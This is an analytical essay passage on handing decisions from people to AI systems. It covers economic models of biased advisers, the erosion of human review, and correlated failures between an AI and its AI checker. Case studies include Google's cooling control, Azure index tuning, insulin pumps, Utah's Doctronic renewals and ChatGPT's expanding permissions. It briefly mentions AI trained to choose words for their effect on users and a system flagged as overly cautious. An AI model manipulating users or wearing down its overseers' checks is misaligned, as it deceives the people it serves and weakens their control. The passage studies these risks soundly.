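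In the standard example, a shop owner must order between 0 and 100 crates of fruit, and every number in that range is equally likely to be the right one. Only her ordering assistant has access to the right number. A wholesaler supplies the assistant, whose target is always ten crates above that number. The owner's loss is the square of the difference between her order and the right number. On a scale where 100 crates equals 1, the assistant's bias b is 0.1.

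If she lets the assistant order, it always orders ten crates too many. Her loss is b², or 0.01.

If the owner believes the number she hears, the assistant will add ten crates. If she expects this and subtracts ten, it will add more. She therefore can't rely on a precise number, and only a rough report is credible. In this example, an adviser can use n different messages only if 2n(n − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the assistant can use at most two. Each message covers a range 4b longer than the one before, or 40 crates here, so "low" covers 0 to 30 crates and "high" covers 30 to 100. The owner orders the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65 crates.

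The assistant has no reason to lie about which range contains the right number. When the right number is exactly 30, the assistant would prefer an order of 40, which is 25 away from either of the two possible orders. It therefore prefers the smaller order when the right number is below 30 and the larger order when it is above 30.

The average squared error over a range of length w is w²/12, so the owner's expected loss is

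(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

That is three times the loss from delegation, though still less than the 0.083 she would lose by always ordering 50.

If she lets the assistant order but caps orders at 90 crates, her loss falls to about 0.0087, slightly less than under full delegation. *Optimal limited authority for principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) also examines an owner who can rule out some decisions in advance but can't promise to accept the adviser's choice among the rest. This owner does better than with full delegation once the bias exceeds about 0.197. Limits on what an AI agent may spend or change are restrictions of this kind, and they can protect its owner without anyone reading each proposal.

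Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This would count against approval steps if AI systems behaved like the advisers in his model.

### Where the models may not fit AI

The advice in the crate example is poor because the assistant adjusts its message to how the owner will read it. A forecasting program with a fixed bias doesn't do this. If it always reports ten crates too many, the owner can subtract ten and lose nothing, so taking its advice is better than delegating to it. The model fits better if training has taught a system to choose its words for their effect on the user, the danger that Yudkowsky and Bengio both described.

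The owner also knows the size and direction of the bias. A company that buys an AI system may know neither, and the bias may differ between kinds of task, so the company may be unable to work out how much it would lose by delegating.

The assistant gets its information for free, but Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011), in *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, calculated what happens when an adviser must pay for each test it runs. Advice was best when the adviser's bias was low, deciding without the adviser was best when it was high, and delegation was best only in a fairly small range in between. The decision maker can threaten to ignore an adviser who hasn't done enough research, which gives the adviser a reason to do more. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert also chooses what to study. An expert who will make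 the decision studies only what he would want to do, while one who must persuade somebody has a reason to learn what that person needs. With AI, these incentives would act on the company that builds or configures the system.

Finally, the crate model ignores the time the owner spends reading the message and placing the order. The case for delegating to save time is therefore separate from Dessein's, and it holds even when the adviser is perfectly honest.

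### Better advice, weaker checking

The catch rate, treated so far as a fixed number, depends on how hard reviewers choose to look. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives the final decision either to a person or to an AI system. The person has to work to learn which option is best, and has less reason to do so if the AI will probably make the decision. An organisation that wants this effort is more likely to let the person decide, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

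There is a similar effect in Aghion and Tirole's model. The boss's gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − αe, where e is the chance that the subordinate is informed and α is the chance that the two agree. If both are 50%, the gain is 75% of the project's value. If both are 95%, it is about 10%. A reviewer of a very good AI system therefore gains little from careful work, however conscientious she was at the start.

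This speeds up the move away from review. In the earlier example, the company's reviewers catch 60% of errors, and each error loses it $100. When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, review is still worth $2.40, which is more than it costs. But if reviewers respond to the better AI by catching only 45% of errors, review is worth $1.80, which is less than it costs, and the company drops it after an improvement of only one percentage point.

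### Competition and convenience

Competition pushes companies to drop reviewers they would rather keep. Take two companies that each bear 30% of the loss from their errors. The first pays $2 per action for review, plus $0.60 for the errors that reviewers miss. The second doesn't review and pays $1.50 per action for its errors, so it can charge $1.10 less. Unless customers can see the difference in quality and will pay for it, the first company must accept lower profits or stop reviewing too.

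If both companies had to bear the whole loss, reviewing would cost $4 per action in total and not reviewing would cost $5, so the careful company could instead charge less. Competition favours whichever method is cheaper for the company, and that depends partly on the rules about who pays for errors. Gwern's prediction that companies without human review will beat those with it therefore also depends partly on those rules.

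Catalini and colleagues make the same point about the whole economy. In their theory, it becomes rational for each company to deploy unchecked AI, because the company keeps the gains and passes part of the risk to others. They add that review may get worse over time even at companies that keep it. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so if AI takes those tasks, there will be fewer experienced reviewers later. The argument is theoretical and concerns the coming years, and they haven't measured these effects.

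A person using an assistant at home has no competitors, but checking its requests still takes time and patience. If a coding assistant asks for her approval 200 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to check, she spends about 33 minutes a day checking. Suppose one of those requests is bad, undoing it would take 20 minutes, and she has a 60% chance of catching it. Checking then saves her 12 minutes a day on average, which is less time than it takes. That gives her a good reason to switch the requests off, and doing so would also let her walk away while the assistant works.

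She also spends time checking every day, whereas a disaster may never come. At 200 actions a day, a one-in-100,000 disaster would happen about once every 500 days. By then she may have forgotten that she changed the setting. When the harm falls on someone else, such as the person who receives a wrong email, her convenience is an even worse guide to whether she should check.

### Does removing review raise output?

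The arithmetic implies large gains in speed, but there is little direct evidence of them. Wang cites a randomised study in which experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools from early 2025, so fast drafts don't guarantee faster work. But the study compared work with and without AI, so it can't show what would have happened if the programmers had used AI and skipped the checking. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger tools of late 2026.

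Companies that sell chip-design software report far larger gains. Synopsys, for example, claims up to a 50-fold speed-up in one process that ends with tested designs. Wang warns that this doesn't mean a chip arrives 50 times sooner, because the figure covers only part of the work, and adds that other companies measure different parts.

The clearest demonstration of AI systems working without people comes from security. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The rules banned human involvement. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws nobody had known about.

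The contest had no comparison group in which people reviewed the systems' work, so it doesn't show how much was gained by removing human review. It does show that unreviewed systems can do useful work at low cost where a program can test the result. A program can check whether a proposed patch stops an attack and passes the software's other tests, but few such tests exist for a reply to a supplier.

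A fair trial would give the same AI system the same tasks with and without human approval, then compare the number of correct results after errors are repaired, including errors that surface months later. Without such a trial, a company that reports higher output after removing review may have counted the time it saved but not the repairs.

### Pressures to keep a person

Liability can make a company count losses that would otherwise fall on others. In the earlier example, the company would keep human review if it had to bear at least two thirds of each loss. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If it has $200,000, a $1 million disaster costs its owners at most $200,000. If one action in 100,000 would cause such a disaster and a reviewer catches 60% of them, review is worth $6 per action to society but only $1.20 to the owners. They will drop it if it costs $2 per action.

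Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that a parent company should bear more liability when it oversees fewer subsidiaries, because it has more real control over them. Applied to AI, that principle could reward a company with lower liability for giving each reviewer too much to check.

Insurance helps with rare disasters because an insurer sees many companies' records. A single company with 10,000 actions will probably see no disaster, but an insurer with 100 such clients should expect about ten. It can then charge each client for a risk that doesn't appear in the client's own records. In the example, a fair premium would be $10 per action without review and $4 with it, so the company would save $6 in premium by spending $2 on review. This works only if the insurer can tell whether reviewers really check, which it can't do from a log of approvals alone.

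Reputation works best as a check on errors that customers notice and can trace. A shop that keeps sending wrong replies will lose business even if nobody sues. A lender whose software wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty may suffer much less, since few of those applicants will find out that the refusal was a mistake.

Correlated failures are a danger for insurers and for anyone who replaces reviewers with a second AI system. If many companies use the same model, one flaw can cause losses at all of them at once, and an insurer that expected a few claims a year may face hundreds in a week. A similar problem arises inside a single company when the system that does the work and the system that checks it make the same mistakes. Ghanem writes the probability that an error escapes as

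P(escape) = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two systems tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard. The first system gets half of the hard tasks wrong and none of the easy ones, for an error rate of 5%. The checker misses 55% of errors on hard tasks and would miss 5% on easy ones, for an average of 10%. If the failures were independent, 0.5% of tasks would end in an uncaught error. In fact 2.75% do, more than five times as many.

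A human reviewer may be worth her cost even if she misses more errors than an automated checker, as long as she misses different ones. Ghanem points out that the reviewer loses some of this independence if she reads the AI's verdict before forming her own view, as happens in most approval steps.

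## Recommendation systems that were given control

Because reviewing proposals takes work, organisations seem likely to let software decide when proposals are frequent and mistakes have minor consequences. This expectation can be compared with what happened to four systems: one cools Google's data centres, one adds indexes to databases, one adjusts insulin doses and one renews prescriptions in Utah. The first three grew out of systems that only advised people. Seven months after its launch, the fourth still needed a doctor to authorise every request, but its makers plan to remove that requirement.

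### Cooling Google's data centres

A data centre cools its servers with pumps, chillers and fans, and operators can combine the settings of this equipment in billions of ways. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators vetted and applied by hand.

The request for direct control came from those operators, whose work the software would take over. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the system had taught the operators some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. This fits Gwern's prediction that customers would want results instead of advice.

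By August 2018 the software controlled the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software then chose the combination that used the least energy within its safety limits and sent it to the data centre. If operators had been required to approve every cycle in a confirmation box, they would have avoided the manual work but still had to supervise the system by making 288 decisions a day.

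Google built in eight safeguards:

1. The software estimates how confident it is in each action and drops the doubtful ones.
2. Two layers of checks vet each action, first against a list of limits that the operators wrote and then against the local control system's own limits.
3. A monitor watches continuously for breaches of the limits.
4. If the software breaches one, the system switches to a neutral state.
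5. The switch is smooth, so that the equipment doesn't change speed or temperature suddenly.
6. The software in the cloud and the equipment on site stay in constant contact.
7. Conventional control rules stand ready to take over.
8. A person can override the software at any time.

None of these requires anyone to approve an action. The operators used to judge each proposal, and now they set the limits within which the software chooses. Google also confined the software to a narrower range of operating conditions than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

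When the software first took control, it improved efficiency by 12% over the historical baseline. Nine months later the improvement was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over about the same period.

Computer Weekly's *Google Deepmind doubles down on AI-led efforts to improve datacentre energy efficiency* reports that the advisory version cut the energy needed for cooling by 40%, but that figure is not directly comparable with the newer system's 30%. The 40% comes from one data centre, while the 30% is an average over several. The 40% also measures the total energy used for cooling, which falls if the building needs less cooling, whereas the 30% measures only the electricity used per unit of cooling. For example, a site that needed 10% less cooling and used 30% less electricity for each unit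 would cut its total by 37%. The narrower operating range also limited the newer system's savings. If the historical baseline included months when operators were already following the software's advice, the 30% would leave out some of the savings from that advice.

The figures therefore can't show whether the software cooled better once it had control, which would require a comparison with similar sites where operators kept carrying out the advice. The data also end in July 2018, so they don't show whether the savings lasted or how far Google widened the limits.

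### Database indexes in Microsoft's cloud

A database index, like the index of a book, lets the database find a few rows without reading a whole table. But it takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever the data changes. Choosing good indexes takes skill. Microsoft's cloud database service, Azure SQL Database, at first recommended indexes, and customers decided whether to create them.

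Customers with many databases had the clearest reason to want more than advice. Microsoft describes SnelStart, a software company that kept a separate database for each of its thousands of customers. It couldn't tune each one by hand, so it gave every database the same design, with too many indexes. A list of recommendations for every database would only have added to SnelStart's work.

Microsoft made automatic tuning available worldwide in early 2016 as an option. It later announced that from January 15, 2018 it would gradually switch the feature on for all customers who had not configured it, and would email them two weeks beforehand. It argued that automatic tuning had proved its value and saved customers money.

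The main safeguard is a test after each change. The service creates an index when the database is quiet, then compares how fast queries run before and after. According to Microsoft, the comparison takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. If performance gets worse or doesn't clearly improve, the service removes the index.

Customers who create a recommended index with their own commands don't get this test. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), a guide for database administrators, explains that pressing the "Apply" button gets them the test, because the service then treats the change as one of its own. An administrator who does everything herself is therefore less protected than one who lets the software make the changes, so she has a good reason to let it, even if she still wants to decide which changes to make.

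The test matters because the recommendations are often wrong. To judge an index before it exists, the software uses the database's query optimiser, which plans how to run each query, to estimate how much work the queries would take with and without the index. *AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) compared such estimates with the processor time that queries actually used. In roughly 20–30% of the sampled cases, a plan that the optimiser estimated would take less work used more processor time. Some plans estimated to take between a half and a tenth of the work used at least twice as much processor time.

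In *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) traced most of the serious slowdowns to one kind of mistake. The optimiser estimates that a step in a query will produce only a few rows, so it plans to look up the matches for each row separately, which a new index makes fast. If the step produces far more rows than estimated, these lookups take much longer than the old plan. An administrator who sees only the recommendation and its estimated benefit can't tell that the estimate is wrong, so she could review thousands of proposals without catching many bad ones. Testing the index on real queries measures the slowdown directly.

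Wu and colleagues cite an earlier report on the service, which found that Microsoft's software had to reverse about 11% of automatically created indexes. In their own experiments on 724 queries, the recommended indexes cut total running time by 47% but significantly slowed 46 of the queries. On one real workload, the queries took 53% longer in total after the tuner added indexes one at a time.

Microsoft later reduced the software's default control. An older copy of its documentation, *Azure Sql Auto-tuning*, lists automatic index creation as on by default. *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) announced that it would be off from March 2020 for new servers and for existing ones that nobody had configured. The announcement says only that the new settings would provide "optimal database performance", so it is unclear whether slowdowns, complaints or something else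 prompted the change. By default, the service still goes back to a query's old plan if the new one is slower. In SQL database in Fabric, a newer Microsoft product, automatic index creation is on by default.

### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it for life. Taking too little lets their blood glucose rise, which damages the body over years, while taking too much can make it fall within hours, low enough that they lose consciousness.

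The first continuous glucose monitors, which use a small sensor under the skin, only supplemented finger-prick tests. A patient who saw a worrying number pricked a finger before choosing an insulin dose. As the sensors became more accurate, patients began to choose doses from the sensor reading alone. Manufacturers then connected the monitors to insulin pumps. *Control-IQ Technology Positively Impacts Patient Reported Outcome Measures and Glycemic Control* describes two versions of the software for a Tandem pump. The earlier version, Basal-IQ, could only suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose. Its successor, Control-IQ, adjusts insulin delivery in response to predicted highs as well as lows.

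University researchers did much of the work behind this change. Control-IQ is based on a system developed at the University of Virginia, and the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases paid for its main trial. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019), who led the trial, give a medical reason for automation: only a minority of patients reach the recommended glucose levels when they manage their own doses.

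Control-IQ has a separate safety module to prevent low glucose, and patients still enter meals into the pump. For the trial, the researchers trained every patient in the closed-loop group to use the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted an exemption for the experimental device, and an independent board oversaw safety.

The trial randomly assigned 168 patients aged 14 to 71 to two groups for 26 weeks. One group of 112 used Control-IQ. The other 56 patients had a glucose monitor and a pump but no closed-loop software, so they had to act on the readings themselves. This comes close to the fair trial that most AI systems lack, because both groups had the readings and only one had software that acted on them.

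Patients using Control-IQ increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time with low glucose also fell by about 13 minutes a day compared with the other group. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One patient using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that can follow from too little insulin.

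The benefit was largest at night, when patients with Control-IQ spent 76% of the time in range, compared with 59% in the other group. During the day the figures were 70% and 59%. Sleeping patients can't act on advice, so direct control has the most to add at night.

In March 2019, during the trial, the researchers found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give an unwanted dose when delivery restarted. They suspended the automatic mode as a precaution, and 33 patients went back to manual control, half of them for two weeks or more. Nobody suffered serious harm. The patients could take over because they still had monitors, working pumps and recent practice in setting doses. Someone who had relied on the software for ten years might find this harder.

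Later studies support the main result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found an average gain of almost 12 percentage points in time in range, but no clear reduction in low glucose during the day. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analysed data from 9,451 users after the system went on sale in the United States in January 2020. The typical user left the automatic mode on 94% of the time, with no significant change over the year. That figure probably overstates how much people use the automatic mode, because the study required at least a year of data and so excluded anyone who gave up earlier.

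With newer systems, patients also don't have to enter a mealtime dose. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested one such system in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*. The 26 patients spent eight weeks with it and eight weeks with their usual insulin treatment, in random order.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to approve an AI system for renewing prescriptions. A patient describes her medical history to a chatbot made by Doctronic, and the chatbot confirms her existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to one of the company's doctors.

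Doctronic didn't drift from an advisory role, because it was designed from the start to act alone. Review by doctors is a temporary first stage. The company proposed the pilot to Utah, which can waive laws for promising AI products. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the head of the state's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues learned of the program from press reports. The board asked the state to suspend it. TechTarget quotes the board's objection that renewing a prescription requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The state continued the pilot but set up a working group with the board.

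The agreement rules out new prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled drugs. Doctronic started with 191 common medicines and left out all injectable ones. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

Accounts of the stages differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes three stages, with doctors reviewing renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them and for the next 1,000 patients after it does. Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers. But Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and then a sample of 10%. With ten categories, Fortune's version would require 2,500 reviews before the system could act alone in all of them.

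Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. They work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| of which the first doctor agreed | about 655 |
| of which the first or a second doctor agreed | about 698 |
| The AI passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
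| of which the doctor found this overly cautious | about 87 |

If the system had acted alone, it would have issued about 65 renewals that the first doctor wanted to hold back for more information. A second doctor approved most of these but did not review the 655 renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

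Because of the 87 overly cautious cases, Doctronic is considering tuning the system to approve more requests. That would save doctors' time, but it could let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated every disagreement between its system and its doctors as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state concluded that guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

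Seven months after the launch, doctors still had to authorise every request, but the program around Doctronic was growing. In October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. Doctronic hopes to add more medicines and, later, new prescriptions for low-risk cases such as some antibiotics.

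### Staged handover or creep

Of the four systems, Control-IQ comes closest to a staged handover. The pump software gained its powers one at a time, but the version that could raise doses as well as suspend them went on sale after a randomised trial, which distinguishes this process from the permission creep it can resemble. Before the trial, the researchers chose their main measure of success, calculated how many patients they needed to detect a gain of 7.5 percentage points, and fixed the order in which they would test other outcomes.

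Utah has published its stages in advance, but the accounts of the agreement describe the end of the first stage as a number of cases, without a score that the system must reach. The number is also small. If doctors review 250 independent cases and find no dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, since

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

Doctronic's founders have spoken of tens of thousands of patients in the first year. At a rate of 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would include 240 dangerous ones. Reviewing the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they were issued would reduce the uncertainty about that rate a good deal, but those patients would already have their medicine.

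Google planned its handover carefully, and the eight safeguards are strong evidence against creep. But the company ran its own tests, and its announcement gives no criterion for the first launch or for widening the operating range later. The widening is easier to neglect, because a slightly looser temperature limit may not attract the attention that a move from advice to control does.

The Azure case is harder to classify because Microsoft and its customers could see it differently. Microsoft offered automatic tuning for about two years before changing the default, and it had records from many databases to learn from. But an administrator who had never opened the settings and missed one email found that the tuning system now had write access to her database. For her this was closer to creep, even though Microsoft had announced the change publicly. Microsoft's partial retreat in 2020 shows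 that a system's permissions can also be reduced.

These four cases can't show how common staged handovers are. A company that plans a handover usually announces it and often publishes the results. A hospital or bank that gradually lets its software do more may leave only a few changed settings as evidence, which no outsider sees.

### Reversibility and fast feedback

Being able to undo a mistake clearly helped in the database case. Microsoft could tolerate reversing one index in nine because a bad index slows some queries only until it is removed. Under the rule for when review is worthwhile, review would add little here, because each error does little harm and a person would catch few of them. The undo is imperfect, though, because the service doesn't stop building an index once it has started, even if the database suddenly becomes busy.

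In all three systems that gained control, the software could measure the result of an action and respond before most errors became serious. An insulin pump gives many small doses, and the monitor shows their effect soon enough for the software to reduce the next ones. Insulin can't be taken back out of the body, so reversibility doesn't explain why this software was given control. Google's cooling software similarly gets new readings every five minutes.

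Prescriptions lack this kind of feedback. Someone can cancel a renewal before the patient collects it, but a side effect may appear weeks later, and she may report it to her own doctor or to nobody. If Doctronic grants a 90-day renewal for a medicine that has become unsuitable, the patient may take it for three months before anyone asks again. Thirty-day renewals would limit the damage but would mean more requests.

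This may help explain why Doctronic has stayed under review while the other systems act alone. It may also be because the pilot is less than a year old, the licensing board has opposed it, and laws normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Or the company may not have treated enough patients to finish the first phase.

### Whether outcomes improved

Only the insulin trials compare a system that acts with one that leaves the action to a person, and patients clearly did better with the system that acts. Some of that gain comes from features of the task that many office jobs lack. The goal is a number that everyone agrees on, a sensor measures it all day, and a person doing the same job would have to sleep.

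The evidence shows that recommended indexes speed up most database workloads and that testing catches many bad indexes, but it doesn't show whether automatic tuning beats a good administrator. This hardly matters for SnelStart's thousands of databases, because no administrator had time to tune each one. A company with one important database and an expert to look after it has a harder choice.

Google's cooling became more efficient under direct control, but the published comparison is with past performance, not with the advisory version. The handover could have been worthwhile even if the software's decisions were no better than before, because it freed the operators from work they disliked. Gamble and Gao don't say how many hours it saved.

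It is too early to tell whether automatic renewal in Utah works better than having a doctor decide on each renewal the AI prepares, and the order of the measurements may make it harder to find out later. The state plans to measure most benefits after the first phase, when doctors will no longer approve each renewal in advance. By then it will have little information for comparison about how patients fared when doctors decided.

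## How chatbots and coding assistants gained write access

A chatbot can act in any service its user connects to it, whereas cooling software and insulin pumps each control one kind of equipment. Chatbots therefore tend to gain write access one service at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT could only answer in text when it launched in 2022. Four years later, it can edit files, send messages and, with the user's approval, buy things. Coding assistants went through a similar change earlier.

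### Programmers went first

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, introduced its assistant Copilot in 2021. Copilot suggested the next line or few lines as programmers typed, and they pressed a key to accept them. By 2025, programmers could give Copilot a whole task instead. It would edit the files itself and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the project's main version.

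With a pull request, a person approves the work after it is done instead of approving each edit beforehand. The assistant has write access to a copy of the project, and a person normally decides whether the changes reach the version customers use. Mistakes in the copy do little harm, because programmers keep old versions and can run automatic tests. Code changes therefore resemble Microsoft's database indexes, which the software could also test and remove.

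Much of ChatGPT's current ability to act comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", assistants that keep working when nobody is talking to them. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's enterprise product team, said at a conference the next month that people could already use Codex to do much of what dots do, but with more effort (reported in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника*). His team worked mainly on making the product feel intuitive and less on building in new technology.

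Codex has since gained a feature that resembles the original Copilot, which predicted a programmer's next line of code in 2021. From October 9, 2026, Codex could suggest the user's next message to it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The feature is on by default for the subscribers who are testing it. Codex now proposes what to do next, though the user still has to send the message, because pressing Tab only accepts the suggestion.

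### ChatGPT's permissions, one app at a time

OpenAI first let ChatGPT call outside services through plugins in 2023, and in 2025 it released agents that could operate a web browser. The company added a ready-made Google Calendar connection in August 2025. Stein notes that somebody had published an unofficial connection for developers eight months earlier.

By December 2025 OpenAI was testing write access for organisations. OpenAI's *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT* describes a beta that let business, enterprise and education customers connect ChatGPT to their own tools through MCP and allow it to make changes there. By April 2026 the ready-made apps for Box, Dropbox, Notion and Linear, which store files, notes and task lists, had gained write access too. According to OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, some of the new actions needed wider "scopes",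 the permissions one online service grants another. OpenAI asked administrators to review these and reauthorise them where necessary, which gave those who had approved narrower access a chance to refuse the wider scopes.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* announced the general release of "workspace agents", which a team can share and which can run a whole workflow on their own. The person who builds an agent sets limits on what it may do in each app. In June, the Slack connection, which had let ChatGPT search a company's messages, began to let it join channels, create reminders and upload files too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* add that this works only in workspaces with actions switched on.

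ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across apps and files, followed on July 9, by the date in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian edition of the release notes. In August it gained more reach, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* record:

- From August 13, ChatGPT could update a user's Google Drive files directly, where she had authorised it.
- From August 20, ChatGPT Work and Codex could send texts through Apple Messages on a Mac. By default, the user has to approve the message and the recipients.
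- From August 25, ChatGPT Work could act on some websites that require a login, for example to book an appointment or sign up for a utility plan. It always asks before it completes a reservation or a payment.

OpenAI said it made the last change so that users could hand over a task and step away while the software kept working. Anthropic gave much the same reason for reducing approvals in Claude Code.

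### What runs without asking

Write access and the approval step have separate settings. In June 2026 OpenAI gave administrators a new control over when ChatGPT asks for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* calls the default setting "Important actions". Under it, ChatGPT read connected apps automatically but asked before taking actions that could have significant effects elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to reverse. Administrators could choose a stricter setting, such as always asking.

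OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

| Setting | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Doesn't ask | Approves low-risk actions; may ask about others or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

The third level applies unless another policy overrides it. A user can't make the fourth the default for her whole account, but she may be able to choose it for a single app. OpenAI doesn't give a complete list of low-risk actions, but it says actions such as sending an email or editing a file may need more review.

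When the approval box appears, the user can allow the current action once. She may also be able to allow all future low-risk actions in that account or choose "Always allow", which lets her remove the approval step just when it is holding her up. OpenAI withholds "Always allow" from members of employer-managed workspaces and from actions that need extra safety review. An employee who gets tired of approving actions therefore can't hand the company's approval step over to the software with one click.

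An organisation can also keep a connection but switch off its write actions. A fault once disabled write actions on some workplace connectors, and OpenAI told administrators they could turn them back on by hand while it repaired the fault. This setting is useful evidence in studying permission creep, because a company that never turned on write actions still has an advisory system, even if its supplier now sells an agent.

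### Dots, which work unasked

Each dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When its user isn't working with it, it reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, explains that it does this background research with read-only tools. Reynar repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

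In the email example at the start, the shop owner's assistant responded to a supplier's message. A dot can also choose which problem to raise. The tester still decided whether to send the invoice, but the software suggested sending it. This is useful when the user has forgotten something, but she may also have more to approve, because the number of proposals no longer depends on how many requests she makes.

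OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that let a dot do some things on its own, and a separate check before it acts. Restricting a dot to advice is harder. According to an October TechCrunch article summarised in Hutchison's *Reading List* (2026), dots would not accept read-only access to a cloud drive. A user who only wanted advice about her files therefore had to grant more than read access and rely on OpenAI's rules to limit how the dot used it. OpenAI agreed that users needed finer controls. A dot's background research is read-only because OpenAI restricts the tools, and OpenAI could change that without asking the drive's provider for more access.

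OpenAI at first offered dots to individuals only on its expensive Pro plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that this was because dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would show how people used them. Large companies on the Enterprise plan got dots as a beta that was off by default. On December 2, about nine weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending dots to the cheaper Plus plan and that they were now on by default for Enterprise.

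Learning from a small group first is part of a staged handover. But Ortiz reports that OpenAI credited more efficient models for the expansion to Plus. Lower running costs are a good reason to sell a product to more people, but they don't show how often the product makes mistakes. A staged handover would also have needed a published limit on mistakes that dots had to meet before the wider release. The new default has less effect than it may appear to, because a dot can't change anything in a company's apps until somebody connects them.

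Competition probably affected the timing. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presents the launch as an answer to Muse, an assistant from Meta. If OpenAI had waited for a year of test results, some customers could have gone to Meta instead.

### Checkout, a reported retreat

Write access can also shrink. During 2026, OpenAI reportedly retreated from an earlier checkout that let people pay for products inside ChatGPT. If buyers were making expensive mistakes, this would be a case of a company taking back control that its software had used badly, but if few shops had joined, it would only be a product that failed to sell.

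An assistant can send an email once its user agrees, but a purchase also needs a shop to accept the order, a payment company to move the money and somebody to handle returns. Any of them can stop the purchase, so people may keep doing actions that need several other parties to cooperate themselves for longer, even if the software could perform them.

The retreat didn't last. In August ChatGPT began to show available restaurant tables, which users could book by selecting them. Ortiz reports that by early December, Plus subscribers in the United States were getting Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. That keeps purchases at step four, acting after approval, while ChatGPT can take low-risk actions in other apps without asking. Developers have also kept building their own payment tools. MCP servers are small programs that offer tools to AI agents, and by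 Stein's count the number that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### What developers install

Product histories show only what companies offer. Stein's study of 177,436 MCP tools, carried out for the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest attempt to measure what people use. He collected public MCP servers from GitHub and the server registry Smithery. He used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that weren't real servers, which helped cut the list from 73,338 candidates to 19,388.

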